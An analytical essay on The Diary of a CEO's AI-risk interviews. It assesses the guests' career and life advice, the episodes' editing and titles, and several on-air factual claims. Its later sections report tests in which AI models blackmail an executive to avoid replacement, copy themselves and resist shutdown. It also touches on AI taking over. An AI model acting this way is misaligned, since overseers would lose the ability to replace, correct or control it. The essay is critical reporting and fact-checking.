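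The best-known version of the advice comes from the end of the interview. Each guest on the show leaves a question for the next, and the one left for Hinton was about the biggest threat to human happiness. He chose joblessness, which he called fairly urgent. Bartlett asked whether people should save money or move to another part of the world, and Hinton said he didn't know. When Bartlett asked what he would tell his own children, Hinton said they had enough money because he had worked for Google for ten years. Bartlett asked what he would say if they didn't, and Hinton said to train to be a plumber. As they said goodbye, he added that people think he is joking about this, and that plumbers are pretty well paid.

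Two months later, Bartlett repeated the story to Gawdat. In the August 2025 interview, also transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he says that Hinton looked him dead in the eye and told him to train to be a plumber. Hinton had been answering a hypothetical question about his own children. Bartlett, who owns a media company, left out the condition about money and presented the advice as meant for him.

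### Choosing a trade

Hinton's advice to train as a plumber follows from his argument about employment, which depends on AI improving faster at mental work than robots do at physical work. Becoming a plumber would not protect anyone from extinction, because an engineered virus would infect plumbers and lawyers alike, and a superintelligence acting to get rid of people would have no reason to spare plumbers.

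Gawdat agreed with the advice to become a plumber, but only "for a while". He told Bartlett that robots would need four or five years to do manual work as well as AI already does office work, and that manufacturers would then need longer to build enough of them. He said everyone should be a plumber for the next five to ten years. Even if his dates are right, a school leaver who spent four years learning the trade would get only one to six years of protected work. The advice suits a plumber who is considering retraining as a paralegal much better than a paralegal who is considering plumbing.

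The advice to become a plumber also gets worse as more people follow it. Hinton distinguished between complaint letters, for which demand is limited, and healthcare, for which it may be almost unlimited. Plumbing is more like complaint letters, because a house has only so many pipes. Suppose a town has work for 100 plumbers and 1,000 of its office workers retrain. Most of them will find no plumbing work, and the original 100 will probably earn less. A careers adviser who recommends plumbing to one client can ignore this effect, but Hinton was speaking to an audience of millions.

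Gawdat also raised the problem that jobs that survive automation still need customers with money. Bartlett had suggested that work based on human contact would grow, and gave the example of his girlfriend, who runs breathwork retreats for women. Gawdat asked who her customers were. Bartlett supposed they were people like accountants, and both men expected AI to replace accountants. An accountant without a salary would stop booking retreats. Gawdat didn't apply this to plumbers, but the same accountant would also put off a new bathroom, so even workers in a safe trade could lose their income.

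Yampolskiy was less reassuring than either of them. Fortune (2025) reported that he thinks automation will reach every worker, including the taxi drivers and fellow teachers who say nobody could replace them. He sees no "plan B" in retraining, because no occupation would be safe. He expects only a few jobs to remain, those that customers want a human to do even if a machine could do them better.

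In 2023 Gawdat had described the same small market. Factories make nearly all cars, he said, but a few buyers still pay for one built by hand. He imagined one or two people buying a future book of his because a human had written it, and being charmed to find a typo. Such work is hard to train for because it depends more on the customer's taste than on the worker's skill. It would also be scarce. The producers summarised Yampolskiy's forecast as AI taking 99% of jobs, which would leave one job for about every hundred of today's workers.

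The producers made those few jobs the selling point. The description of The Diary Of CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025) opens with a warning that AI could end humanity. A list of surviving jobs is odd next to that warning, especially from a guest who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly destroy us. When the producers released a clip from the interview the following May, they again emphasized employment. The full title of The Diary Of CEO's *AI Safety Expert Predicts The Next 20 Years!* (2026) includes the question of whether AI will really take all jobs. In the description, the producers introduce the jobs that AI might replace before they ask whether it is too late to regain control.

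### Learning to use AI

Gawdat's advice was for getting through a bad period, which was a different threat from Hinton's or Yampolskiy's. In 2023 he put the chance of AI wiping people out for its own reasons at zero for at least the next 50 to 100 years. By August 2025 he expected 12 to 15 years of hardship, with a clear downturn starting in 2027, followed by an age of abundance. He blamed the hardship on people using AI to fight wars, watch their citizens and keep the profits, and expected it to end once AI took over from those people.

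He recommended that people learn to use AI, get better at connecting with others, question what they are told, and behave ethically so that AI learns from good examples.

He had argued in 2023 that people should learn to use AI. He said a person using AI would take your job before AI did, and that people who learned the tools would be able to do the work of ten who didn't. He later gave his own company as an example. It consisted of himself, another engineer and a lot of AI, and he thought it would once have needed 350 developers.

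This is sensible advice for one employee. In an office of ten, the first person to master the tools may well be the one who keeps their job. But if all ten master them and the amount of work doesn't grow, the office needs only one. When Bartlett quoted Hinton the saying about a person using AI, Hinton thought it was true but pointed out that many jobs would then need far fewer people. Learning to use AI can affect who keeps a job, but it does little to preserve the total number of jobs unless cheaper work creates enough new demand.

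Gawdat also gave a reason to think that the advantage won't last. He told Bartlett that AI already adds 50 to 80 points to his IQ, an estimate based on comparing himself with cleverer people he had worked with. If AI could add 4,000 points for everyone, he said, it would hardly matter whether they started with 100 or 130. His point is reasonable, although the numbers don't mean much, because an IQ score compares a person with other people and nobody can score 4,000. If AI eventually does nearly all the thinking, being a little better at using it won't protect anyone's salary.

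Gawdat had another reason for wanting people to use AI, which was to influence how it behaves. In 2023 he compared AI systems to children who learn their values from the people who talk to them. Superman became a hero, he said, because the couple who raised him told him to protect and serve. Gawdat calculated that if 1% of people set AI a good example, it would learn to disobey bad people.

Of all the personal advice in these interviews, this comes closest to addressing loss of control, because it is meant to change AI's goals. But it probably overstates the listener's influence. Companies decide which conversations to train their systems on and which answers to reward, so politeness to a chatbot may never affect the next model. In Russell's account, a system can also understand good values and still pursue something else.

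### Money

Hinton said less about money than about plumbing, but his family's finances explain much of his advice. He recommended plumbing to people without the kind of capital he had secured for his own children. He told Bartlett that he went to Google at 65 because he wanted to be sure that his son, who has learning difficulties, would never end up on the street. He needed several million dollars, which he couldn't earn as an academic. He had tried teaching an online course, but it made him nothing. So he and two students set up a small company and auctioned it to the big technology firms.

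Savings give someone who loses a job time to retrain or wait, as long as the rest of the economy carries on. They would be useless if AI killed everyone, and they might not be worth much in Gawdat's age of abundance, when machines would make almost everything for next to nothing. Hinton splits his savings between banks, which guards against a much smaller danger than the extinction he is famous for warning about.

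Bartlett told Gawdat that billionaires who work on AI keep telling him in private that people will have a great deal of free time, and that they are investing in football clubs, live music and festivals. Few listeners can buy a football club, so the strategy is hard to copy. It also depends on people without jobs being able to afford tickets, so Gawdat's question about the breathwork retreats applies here too. It could work if governments pay everyone a generous basic income, but Gawdat doubts that they would keep paying it.

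### Relationships and children

Hinton's remarks about his family began as an ordinary part of the show, with regrets that did not depend on AI. Bartlett asked what he would have done differently, and Hinton, who had been obsessed with work, said he wished he had spent more time with his second wife, who died of pancreatic cancer, and with his children when they were little.

Bartlett connected the two subjects a few minutes later. He said that people assume their loved ones will always be there, and that perhaps humanity assumes the same about itself, even though the dinosaurs died out. Hinton agreed that we may be near the end unless we do something soon. The comparison let listeners feel something about extinction by relating it to a loss they could imagine. It also made the danger sound like a death in the family, which people prepare for by making the most of the time left. People can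 also respond to the danger with research and regulation, which might still prevent extinction.

Gawdat offered similar advice as a direct response to AI. In August 2025 Bartlett asked him what to do. Gawdat told him about the four skills, and Bartlett asked again: "What should I do?" Gawdat told Bartlett, who was 32, that he didn't have many years to live, "not in this capacity", and should live them fully. He meant that work, money and daily life would all change, and he added that Bartlett's life at 62 would look like either *Star Trek* or *Star Wars*. Bartlett asked a third time, and Gawdat told him to love his girlfriend, spend more time in nature and find connection with more people.

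The advice to spend more time with loved ones is probably the soundest in any of the interviews, because it makes sense whether AI ends the world, takes people's jobs, or changes very little. For the same reason, listeners can't learn much about AI from it. Evenings at home also leave less time for training or overtime, which could matter in a shrinking job market.

Gawdat also presented human connection as a way to stay employed. He said the people who connect best with others will still have jobs, even if they aren't the cleverest. He had been less sure in 2023, when Bartlett told him about an influencer who had made an AI copy of herself and earned more than $70,000 in a week from men who sent it voice messages. Asked whether artificial relationships could replace human ones, Gawdat said that some people would prefer them. If they do, AI will also compete for jobs that depend on human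 connection.

Gawdat's most consequential advice was about having children. In 2023 he said that people who already had children should go and kiss them, but that those who didn't should perhaps wait a couple of years before having any. When Bartlett asked whether this was because of AI, Gawdat described a "perfect storm" of AI, economic trouble, political conflict and climate change.

He advised waiting to get "a bit of certainty". Putting off an irreversible decision can make sense if the delay does little harm and brings useful information, but this delay was unlikely to help much. In the same interview, he said he expected unfamiliar territory until the end of the 2040s, so a child born two years later would still have grown up during it. Two years after the interview, he moved the clear downturn to 2027. A couple who took his advice and had a baby in 2025 or 2026 would have had it just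 before the years he now feared most. Waiting can also do more harm to some people than others, since a woman of 38 has much more to lose from it than one of 25.

The risk of extinction is a weak reason to wait two years before having children. Gawdat wasn't expecting extinction, and was asking parents to consider that their children might have a hard childhood. Someone who expected extinction soon would have a stronger reason to hesitate, but it would be a reason not to have children at all, since waiting two years would make no difference.

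### Meaning without work

Gawdat and Hinton disagreed about what people would lose along with their jobs. Hinton thought a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, would be a good start because it would stop people starving. But he said many people get their dignity from their work and wouldn't be happy being paid the same money to sit around. Gawdat called the idea that work is our purpose a capitalist lie. He argued that most people want to love their families and eat well, and would be glad to do it without a 60-hour week. Bartlett objected that he enjoyed building his business and was going to work that afternoon, a Saturday, and Gawdat told him to carry on if he enjoyed it.

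Hinton and Gawdat may have been thinking of different situations. Somebody who loses a job while their neighbours keep theirs loses status and company as well as pay, which supports Hinton's view. If nobody had to work, not working would carry less shame, and people might organise their lives around something else, as many retired people do. Gawdat is describing that later world, but he forecasts 12 to 15 hard years before it, and Hinton's worry describes those years well.

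If Yampolskiy's forecast came true, people would gain 60 to 80 free hours a week, which Fortune counted as a plus. That is more time than most full-time jobs take, and it doesn't come with an income. Musk advised people to do interesting and useful work, but he had no answer to his own question of how anyone would feel useful once AI did the job better. Russell had the same worry about the idle humans in the Culture novels. All of this assumes that people are still alive and have enough to live on, so the problem of meaning arises only if AI goes fairly well.

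### What one person can do

This kind of advice is reasonable on a programme about extinction. Even Hinton's estimate leaves an 80 to 90% chance that AI doesn't wipe us out, and people in those futures will need to earn a living. An 18-year-old can't change the odds of extinction by picking the right course, so it makes sense to pick one for the futures in which the choice will matter, and to ask a well-informed guest about them. Hinton's best guess was that superintelligence is 10 to 20 years away, which is long enough for a first career. A listener who shares Yampolskiy's 99% estimate has less reason to start years of training and more reason to do something enjoyable now.

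Talking about jobs also makes the subject easier to think about. Hinton, who has studied these systems for decades, said he still couldn't take in the danger emotionally, so a listener who has just heard of it is unlikely to. Bartlett told Gawdat in 2023 that people attend to whatever is most pressing. He had asked a small group whether they would take a thousand pounds if it released as much carbon as every private jet does in a year, and most said anonymously that they would. The poll was informal, but parents who would switch off a discussion of machine goals may well listen to one about what their daughter should study.

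The advice becomes a problem when it replaces discussion of the danger that prompted it. Hinton's answer about extinction was much less quotable than his answer about plumbing. When Bartlett asked what an average person worried about the future should do in their own life, Hinton said there wasn't much they could do. He compared the problem to climate change, which he said people won't solve by separating plastic bags from compost. The one thing they could do, he said, was press governments to make companies work on safety.

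Gawdat gave more personal advice than anyone else, but he was also the sharpest critic of relying on it. He said friends had assured him that resilient Americans would respond to AI by becoming entrepreneurs. He asked whether they expected that of a truck driver who had lost his job to an autonomous truck, or of a single mother with three jobs. He wanted ministries of labour to plan for such people before they were out of work. Most of the guests' suggestions can be followed by somebody with savings, free evenings and a good education, but the people most exposed to the losses the guests predicted often have none of these. Advice aimed at individuals can also make these people's bad luck look like a failure to prepare.

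Towards the end of that interview, Bartlett said he would respond by working on the AI tools, spending more time outside and lobbying the government. Learning the tools might help his business, and time outside would probably do him good whatever happens. Only the lobbying could make a catastrophe less likely, and a great many other people would have to lobby too.

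## How do the episodes create their emotional tone, and do the titles match what was said?

The Diary of a CEO's first AI warning was *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, a June 2023 interview with Gawdat. Bartlett opened it by saying that this was probably the most important podcast episode he had ever recorded, and that some of it might leave listeners uncomfortable, upset or sad. He was releasing it anyway because he believed people had to start a conversation if they wanted to avoid the future they might be heading for.

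A nervous listener could take this as a chance to switch off. Everyone else learned before Gawdat spoke that something extraordinary was coming, and probably listened more anxiously as a result. Bartlett then asked viewers to subscribe. The share of the channel's viewers who had not subscribed had fallen from 74% to 69% in two months, and he wanted to get it down to 50%. The change of subject is jarring in a transcript, but regular viewers had probably heard the request so often that they hardly noticed it.

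The producers labelled the interview an "emergency episode", although Gawdat rejected that word during it. Bartlett's second question was whether Gawdat thought this was an emergency, and Gawdat answered, "I don't like the word. It is an urgency." He wanted people to respond quickly and intelligently, and feared that panic would lead them to repeat what happened with Covid.

### The opening trailer

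Before the first question, viewers usually get two or three minutes of extracts, introductions and a request to subscribe. The trailer for Harris's interview on The Diary of a CEO, *AI Expert*, lasts less than two minutes and starts with him comparing AI to a flood of "digital immigrants" with the ability of Nobel Prize winners, who will work for less than the minimum wage. He says AI companies describe a different future in private than in public, and that nobody agreed to let six people decide for eight billion. An introduction credits him with correctly predicting the dangers of social media.

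Then somebody, evidently Harris, asks for a second to collect himself. That short sentence takes up about eight seconds in the transcript, so the editors seem to have kept the pause. "We can't let it happen," he continues, then describes companies racing to build a digital god and an AI model blackmailing an executive to avoid being replaced. Bartlett admits he is finding it really hard to be hopeful. Harris replies that he isn't naive, but that people have done hard things before and can choose a different future.

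In the interview, long explanations separate moments like these, and cutting them together can change how a line comes across. About sixteen minutes in, Harris said we were heading for change faster than society was prepared for. He was answering people who might relax on hearing that AGI could be some years away. In the trailer, almost the same sentence comes straight after the digital immigrants, so he seems to be talking about jobs. The distortion isn't serious, because he does expect companies to replace their workers, but the editors kept his warning without the reason he gave for it.

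### Confession and regret

Bartlett asks scientists who helped develop AI how they feel about having done it. The chapter headings for Bengio's interview on The Diary Of A CEO include a question less than three minutes in about whether he brought dangerous technology into the world, and one near the end about his regrets. Russell's interview on the show also has a chapter on regrets, and a later chapter of about eight minutes on whether the subject weighs on him.

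Hinton gave a mild answer. He told The Diary Of A CEO that the danger "sort of takes the edge off" his life's work, and that he was sad AI would not be used only for good, but he didn't feel particularly guilty. He said nobody expected such fast progress forty years ago, and researchers whose programs could barely do anything didn't worry about them taking over. Bartlett again invited him to express remorse, asking him to imagine finding out in 30 or 50 years that AI had led to human extinction. Hinton said he would use that knowledge to get people to tell their governments to make companies work on safety.

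Hinton's most personal moment came about 50 minutes in, after the clip of Musk, when he admitted that he hadn't come to terms with his children's future. Bartlett said little, asking only what he meant, then why, then in what way, and with each answer Hinton moved from his own feelings towards the danger itself. He said he didn't like to think about what could happen, because it could be awful. Listeners had good reason to take notice when he said there was something he couldn't face, because he had spent most of an hour calmly discussing cyberattacks, viruses and battle robots.

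Hinton's confession is good evidence that he believes his warning, since he had no obvious reason to invent it. But it doesn't make the warning more likely to be true, because his distress about his children was a reaction to his own uncertain judgement of the risk. He had already said that nobody knows how to estimate that risk.

Bartlett confesses as well, telling Hinton that a billionaire friend had warned him, across a kitchen table in London, about the head of one of the biggest AI companies. According to the friend, this man privately expects a dystopia in which people no longer work, and doesn't care about the harm. Bartlett said he now watches the man's interviews and thinks he is lying, that this has haunted him a little, and that it is part of why he has so many conversations about AI. In November he told Harris about a similar kitchen-table warning on The Diary Of A CEO. The story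 makes listeners feel they are hearing something powerful people would rather keep quiet. They can't check it, because Bartlett didn't name the friend or the executive.

### Family

Hinton talked about his children because Bartlett asked, as he often does with guests. Bengio's interview has a chapter of almost four minutes called "Love for My Children Is Why I'm Raising the Alarm". Parents can picture one child growing up in a worse world more easily than the deaths of eight billion people, and they will probably trust a guest who has the same worry.

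Harris said that two days before the interview, a close friend's mother rang him. Her daughter had just called her in tears, saying that somebody was holding her hostage and wanted money. Harris was worried enough to track his friend down and make sure she was safe. The call was a scam using an AI copy of her voice. Bartlett had just remarked that his relationship with his girlfriend "runs on voice", so listeners could easily imagine getting such a call about someone they loved.

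The story about the voice scam is a fair illustration of misuse and a useful warning. But most of the interview was about a race to build uncontrollable machines, and a voice scam is not evidence that AI will escape human control. Listeners frightened by the phone call may carry that fear over to the larger claim.

### Countdowns

In his first answer in 2023, Gawdat told Bartlett that the change was imminent and that he was talking about 2025 and 2026, not 2040. Yampolskiy's interview on The Diary Of A CEO has chapters on 2027, 2030, 2045 and 2100. Fortune quotes him as saying that the question about automation is how soon "you" will be fired, not whether it's possible. Addressing a labour market forecast to one person and adding a deadline makes it more alarming.

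The producers also put deadlines in the titles of the interviews with Harris, Russell and Bengio, which they released between 27 November and 18 December 2025. Russell's was 2030. Harris's and Bengio's titles, three weeks apart, both contain the sentence "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes". A campaigner and a computer scientist are unlikely to have both come up with those words, so the producers probably reused a formula that they thought worked.

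Hinton was less specific about timing. When Bartlett suggested that superintelligence might be a decade away, Hinton agreed that it might, but said it could also be even closer or as much as 50 years off. He then guessed 10 to 20 years. Neither the title nor the description of his episode includes a date.

### Jokes

Hinton was also the funniest of these guests. To explain what life is like for a species that isn't the most intelligent, he told Bartlett to "ask a chicken". He described a video of the US education secretary talking about bringing AI into classrooms, except that she thought it was called "A1". When Bartlett told the story about the AI executive, Hinton said he was trying to work out which of three people it was. He said he could speak more freely than his colleagues because he was old and unemployed.

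Jokes give listeners a rest, which they may need during a 90-minute discussion of human extinction. They also make Hinton seem sane, because people expect someone predicting disaster to be solemn, and a man who laughs at his own failure to retire is harder to dismiss as a fanatic. Some of the jokes also support the argument. The chicken joke makes the same point as Russell's gorillas in three words, and Hinton followed the story about "A1" by saying that these are the people in charge.

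### How Hinton, Gawdat and Harris sounded

Hinton relied on understatement. He said the ways AI could get rid of people would all, "of course, be very nasty". He said using autonomous weapons to invade small countries is "not a nice thing to do". Two days before the interview, a friend's drone, which cost less than £200, had followed him through the woods in Sussex from about two metres behind. He called it spooky. Because he described the dangers so mildly, listeners had to work out for themselves how alarming they were, and he never sounded as if he was trying to frighten them.

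Gawdat was warmer and told longer stories. He described walking past a room of robot arms at Google that kept trying and failing to pick up children's toys. One Friday an arm picked up a soft yellow ball, and he joked that the company had spent millions of dollars on a yellow ball. By Monday every arm was picking up every yellow ball. He said this was when he decided to leave. He praised the people involved, calling his colleagues geniuses who wanted to make the world better and Google's chief executive, who had said he couldn't stop developing AI, a wonderful human being.

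Gawdat then said he thinks the machines are alive and will feel more emotions than people do. He defined fear as the judgement that a future moment is less safe than the present, and argued that a machine could make that judgement. His definition also fits the start of an episode, when the producers tell viewers that the future is less safe than the present and then ask them to keep watching.

Harris sounded the most urgent. He explained the AI race in the first person, as if he were a company leader afraid of becoming "forever a slave to their future". He compared AGI to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner unlimited power. This makes the logic of the race easy to follow and gives his account momentum. He told Bartlett that he was describing what people at the top of the industry believe, but because he spoke in the first person, a listener who joins halfway through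 could mistake those beliefs for his own.

On The Great Simplification (2026), another long-interview podcast, he said that people who hear about the many risks of AI feel overwhelmed and shut down. He recommends being clear-eyed about the problem so that people can choose what to steer towards. He gave Bartlett a similar reason for coming on the show, saying that people hear both that AI will cure cancer and that it will kill everyone, and are confused. The interview gave him more than two hours to sort this out. A trailer that goes from job losses to a digital god to blackmail in under two minutes seems much more likely than the full interview to overwhelm people.

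### The turn to hope

The trailer for Harris's interview ends on a hopeful line, and the producers often end their written descriptions that way too. Their list of what Hinton explains starts with human extinction and ends with better healthcare and education. Their list for Kokotajlo starts with what he saw inside OpenAI and ends with a plan for "abundance and a future worth living in".

Hinton wouldn't end the conversation on a hopeful note. Asked for a closing message, he said there was still a chance of developing AI that won't want to take over, and that people should put enormous resources into finding out how. When Bartlett asked whether he was hopeful, he said he was agnostic. Bartlett suggested that he must lean one way when lying in bed at night, but Hinton said again that he didn't know and that it depended on his mood. The episode still ended warmly, although nobody had given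 listeners a reason to feel safer. Bartlett thanked Hinton for a lifetime of exceptional work, said he was probably the first Nobel Prize winner he had ever talked to, and called it a tremendous honour. Then they joked about plumbing.

Bartlett seems to have wondered how these conversations affect people. A three-minute chapter towards the end of Yampolskiy's interview is called "Do These Conversations Make People Feel Good?"

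### Comparing the packaging with the interviews

The producers' titles and descriptions often sound more certain than the guests did, and a few contradict what the guests said.

| Guest | What the producers wrote | What the guest said, or what the description contains |
|---|---|---|
| Gawdat (2023) | This is an "emergency episode" | He didn't like the word, and called it "an urgency" |
| Hinton | "We've Already Lost Control!" | "We simply don't know" whether we can make AI not want to take over |
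| Hinton | "A real 20% chance" of human extinction | 10 to 20%, which he called "just gut" |
| Hinton | Speaking out about AI got him "SILENCED" | Google encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, but he felt he would censor himself |
| Hinton | He feels "deep REGRET" | He feels sad, but not particularly guilty |
| Yampolskiy | Only five jobs will remain in 2030 | The description and chapter headings don't name the five |
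| Yampolskiy | "Proof" that we live in a simulation | The description has "almost certainly" |
| Harris | Everything changes in two years | He said the timing of AGI wasn't clear, and that most of the industry expects it in two to ten years |
| Bengio | "These Jobs Won't Exist in 24 Months!" | The description and chapter headings don't name the jobs or mention 24 months |
| Kokotajlo | A 70% chance of AI going "horribly wrong" | The description has a 70% chance of extinction, then of "catastrophe" |
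| Karen Hao | She is an "AI whistleblower" | The description introduces her as an investigative journalist |

The title of Hinton's episode, "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!", is the least accurate. The producers wrote it in the first person, so it looks like a quotation, and it suggests that he spent years warning people who ignored him. But he told Bartlett that he was slow to recognise the danger and did so only a few years ago, although other people had seen it 20 years ago.

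The claim that Hinton was silenced is a worse match for what he said. He said he left Google mainly because he was 75, wanted to retire and was making more mistakes when he programmed. He chose the exact date so that he could speak freely at a conference at MIT. He said he could have talked about AI safety while still at Google, but it would have felt wrong to damage the company that employed him. He wasn't angry with Google and thought it had behaved responsibly. The closest the interview comes to supporting the claim is Bartlett's remark, at the very end, that many people still working in the industry will speak only in private.

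The Diary Of A CEO's producers also wrote in the description that Hinton "breaks his silence", although he had begun warning the public two years earlier. They refer to six "DEADLY THREATS", presumably the six he discussed with Bartlett before superintelligence. Those include social media echo chambers and unemployment, which do a lot of harm but which most people wouldn't call deadly. The deepest regret he expressed was not spending more time with his wife and children.

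In Yampolskiy's title, the producers used a precise number where he had offered a general idea. He makes an exception for jobs that customers want a human to do, which could be any number of occupations. Someone who clicked to find out which five careers to consider would not have come away with a usable list. Bengio's title has the same appeal, since anyone with a job will want to know whether it is among "these jobs". One of his chapter headings is about AI already replacing jobs at an alarming rate, but that is a claim about the present and has no end date.

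Harris's title is better supported. According to a summary published with the transcript of his interview on The Diary Of A CEO, he considers the next two years critical and thinks AI research could run away by 2027. Two years is therefore a fair description of when he thinks people need to act, but a poor one of when everything will change, because his range for AGI went up to ten years. In the description of The Diary Of A CEO's *AI Expert* (2025), the producers went further and wrote that he warns AI will blackmail humans, hack democracy and threaten jobs "by 2027". They also asked listeners to share the episode widely and offered points to those who used a special link.

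In their description of Kokotajlo's interview on The Diary Of A CEO, the producers apply his 70% figure to both extinction and catastrophe. For catastrophe they write "as high as 70%", which makes the figure sound like an upper limit. The more prominent title uses the vaguer phrase "horribly wrong", so it is more cautious than the description about what would happen.

The producers also often suggest that a guest is revealing secrets. The word "whistleblower" suits Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI and, according to the producers, gave up $2 million rather than stay silent. It doesn't suit Hao, the guest on The Diary of a CEO's *AI Whistleblower* (2026). She is a reporter who learned about OpenAI by talking to 90 of its employees, and the word would fit those employees better. The producers also used "finally" for both Gawdat and Kokotajlo, which misleadingly suggests that they hadn't spoken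 out before. Gawdat had already published a book on the dangers of AI, which Bartlett mentioned in the interview. Kokotajlo had published *AI 2027* and discussed it at length on the 80,000 Hours Podcast ten months earlier.

### How the producers choose titles

YouTube lets channels show different thumbnails, and more recently different titles, to different viewers and keep the version that leads people to watch for longest. A show of this size probably uses the tool, but the public evidence about these episodes is thin and indirect. Summify, which publishes machine-written summaries of videos, has a page on Kokotajlo's interview with a web address that contains a different title from the one in the podcast feed. The address of its page on Hinton's interview for The Diary Of A CEO includes the words "they keep silencing me", which aren't in the current title.

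So the producers probably used more than one title for each interview. They may have been testing which title attracted more viewers, or they may have changed their minds. Neither title for Hinton's interview matches what he said.

If they do run such tests, that could explain the exaggeration without anybody intending to mislead. Suppose a producer writes three titles for every interview and keeps the one that does best with viewers. The test measures only what people watch, so a title can win even if the guest would disagree with it. Over dozens of episodes, the producer will tend to keep the more dramatic titles, even after writing accurate ones just as often. Hinton described the same mechanism to Bartlett when discussing YouTube and Facebook. He said they want clicks so that they can sell advertisements, and that people click on material that is "more and more extreme".

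The Diary of a CEO gave a calmer title to its clip of Yampolskiy, *Most Replayed Moment* (2026). The title phrases the claim about jobs as a question and leaves out the five surviving jobs and the simulation. A clip for people who already follow the show may not need to attract new listeners the way a new interview does.

### The case for strong titles

Attracting strangers is also the best argument for the titles. A sober title would mostly have reached people who already knew Hinton's views. Few people would choose to spend an evening on a lecture about neural networks, but some of the others will click on a video in which a Nobel Prize winner appears to say that we have lost control. They will then hear him explain how digital copies of a network share what they learn, argue for seven minutes that machines could have feelings, and ask whether Bartlett would still be conscious if somebody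 replaced his brain cells one at a time with tiny machines that behaved the same way. This is demanding material for a business podcast. Bartlett told Hinton that politicians, entrepreneurs and "some royal people" had said they listen.

People who click can also hear the guest correct the impression the title gives, if they keep watching. Hinton calls his 10 to 20% estimate a gut feeling within the first eleven minutes. After about half an hour, he says we don't know whether AI can be made safe, and he talks about guilt shortly after that. He doesn't address whether Google silenced him until an hour and a quarter in. Many people will see only the title in a list of videos and never hear any of this.

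The argument is a good defence of dramatic titles, but a title can be dramatic without being false. The producers could have used a title in which Hinton says that we simply don't know whether we can stop AI from wanting to take over. Those are nearly his own words, and they are frightening enough coming from the man known as the godfather of AI. The producers came close to this with Russell's title, "2030 Might Be The Point Of No Return!", which is dramatic but includes the word "might".

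The title's accuracy can also affect whether people act on Hinton's request. He came on the show to ask them to press their governments for more work on safety, arguing that this work still has a chance of succeeding. Someone who believes the title, and thinks we have already lost control, has no reason to do what he asked.

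## How accurate are the factual claims made on air?

It will take years to check the guests' forecasts, but the guests supported them with claims about the past and present, which people can check now. Each claim in the table helped support a warning or establish a guest's authority, and most contain a number or refer to a particular law or experiment. These claims are a selection, so they can't show what share of everything said on the show is true. No independent organisation seems to have published a fact-check of the AI episodes, although the BBC has examined the show's health episodes.

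| Who | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Cyberattacks rose about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024 | Exaggerated |
| Hinton | EU rules on AI exempt military uses | Accurate |
| Hinton | The law requires big companies to maximise profits | Wrong |
| Harris | Leading AI models chose blackmail in 79 to 96% of tests | Accurate for the five models Anthropic featured, but stripped of context |
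| Harris and Bengio | AI systems copy themselves and resist being shut down | Accurate for some tests; Harris left out the context |
| Harris | AI writes 70 to 90% of the code at AI companies | Exaggerated in 2025, closer to the truth now |
| The producers | Yampolskiy coined the term "AI safety" in 2010 | Probably accurate, but stripped of context |
| Gawdat | ChatGPT had an IQ of 155, close to Einstein's | Exaggerated |
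| Gawdat | Google's robot arms learned to pick up yellow balls over a weekend | Real experiment, but the weekend is impossible to check |
| Gawdat | The US arsenal cost $24 to 26 trillion | Impossible to trace, and probably far too high |

### Hinton's cyberattack figure

Hinton put cyberattacks first on his list of dangers. He told The Diary Of A CEO that they increased "by about a factor of 12, 1,200%" between 2023 and 2024, probably because large language models make phishing (trying to trick people into giving away their passwords) much easier.

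Hinton didn't name a source, but his number is very close to one from SlashNext (2023), a company that sells protection against phishing. In October 2023, it reported that malicious phishing emails had increased 1,265% between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023. BetaNews rounded the figure down in its headline, *Phishing emails increase over 1,200 percent since ChatGPT launch*, which is nearly how Hinton put it.

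If Hinton's figure came from SlashNext, the claim had become broader by the time he made it on the podcast. SlashNext's figure was for phishing emails, while cyberattacks also include break-ins through faulty software and floods of traffic that knock websites offline. The company's count also stopped in September 2023, so it can't show what happened in 2024. Hinton's arithmetic slightly understated the increase, since a rise of 1,265% means nearly fourteen times as many emails.

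The original figure also needs some caution. SlashNext's researchers analysed billions of email, mobile and browser threats, according to SiliconANGLE's *SlashNext report uncovers 1,265% increase in phishing emails in a year* (2023). A security company mostly sees attacks aimed at its own customers, so its count can rise because it has more customers or detects attacks better. It also has a commercial interest in people worrying about phishing.

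More emails don't necessarily mean more victims, either. The FBI received about 880,000 internet crime complaints in 2023 and about 860,000 in 2024, although reported losses rose by a third. Many victims never complain, and the FBI's figures cover mainly the United States, but a twelvefold rise in attacks would probably still have shown up in them.

Hinton was more careful about the cause, which he said was "probably" language models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, near the start of the period SlashNext covered, but that timing alone doesn't prove that criminals were using it. SlashNext's chief executive, Patrick Harr, conceded to BetaNews that there had been "some debate" about how much generative AI had influenced cybercrime, though he was convinced that criminals were using it.

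Hinton's worry that AI helps hackers now looks more reasonable than his number does. According to a summary of Bengio's December 2025 interview on The Diary Of A CEO, state-sponsored attackers had by then used Anthropic's systems despite the company's safety protections. Such an attack is better evidence for Hinton's worry than a count of emails.

### Hinton on the law

Hinton was right that the European rules exempt military uses of AI. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, does not apply to systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army gives such a system to the police, the Act applies to the police's use of it.

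He concluded that governments are willing to regulate companies and people but not themselves. That goes too far, because the Act also limits police use of live facial recognition and bans public authorities from some kinds of social scoring. But the clause does exclude the autonomous weapons he was worried about.

Hinton was wrong to say, twice, that the law obliges big companies to maximise their profits. Many people believe this, but American courts generally give directors wide freedom to decide what serves a company in the long run. Directors can justify spending on safety, for example, because a disaster would be bad for business. The claim fits AI companies especially poorly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose, and a non-profit controlled OpenAI when he gave the interview.

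Companies are under pressure to make money because shareholders can replace directors who don't. But commercial pressure leaves executives with more choice than a legal duty would. Bartlett took Hinton to mean that "we almost can't blame the company", which would be reasonable if the law gave its directors no alternative. Hinton's case for regulation doesn't depend on the mistake, because competition alone could push companies into doing harm.

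### The blackmail test

Harris's main evidence that today's AI is already uncontrollable was a blackmail test. In the test, as he described it on The Diary Of A CEO, an AI model reads a fictional company's emails, which show that the company plans to replace it and that an executive is having an affair. The model then blackmails the executive. Harris said that Anthropic went on to test all the leading models and that all of them did this between 79 and 96% of the time.

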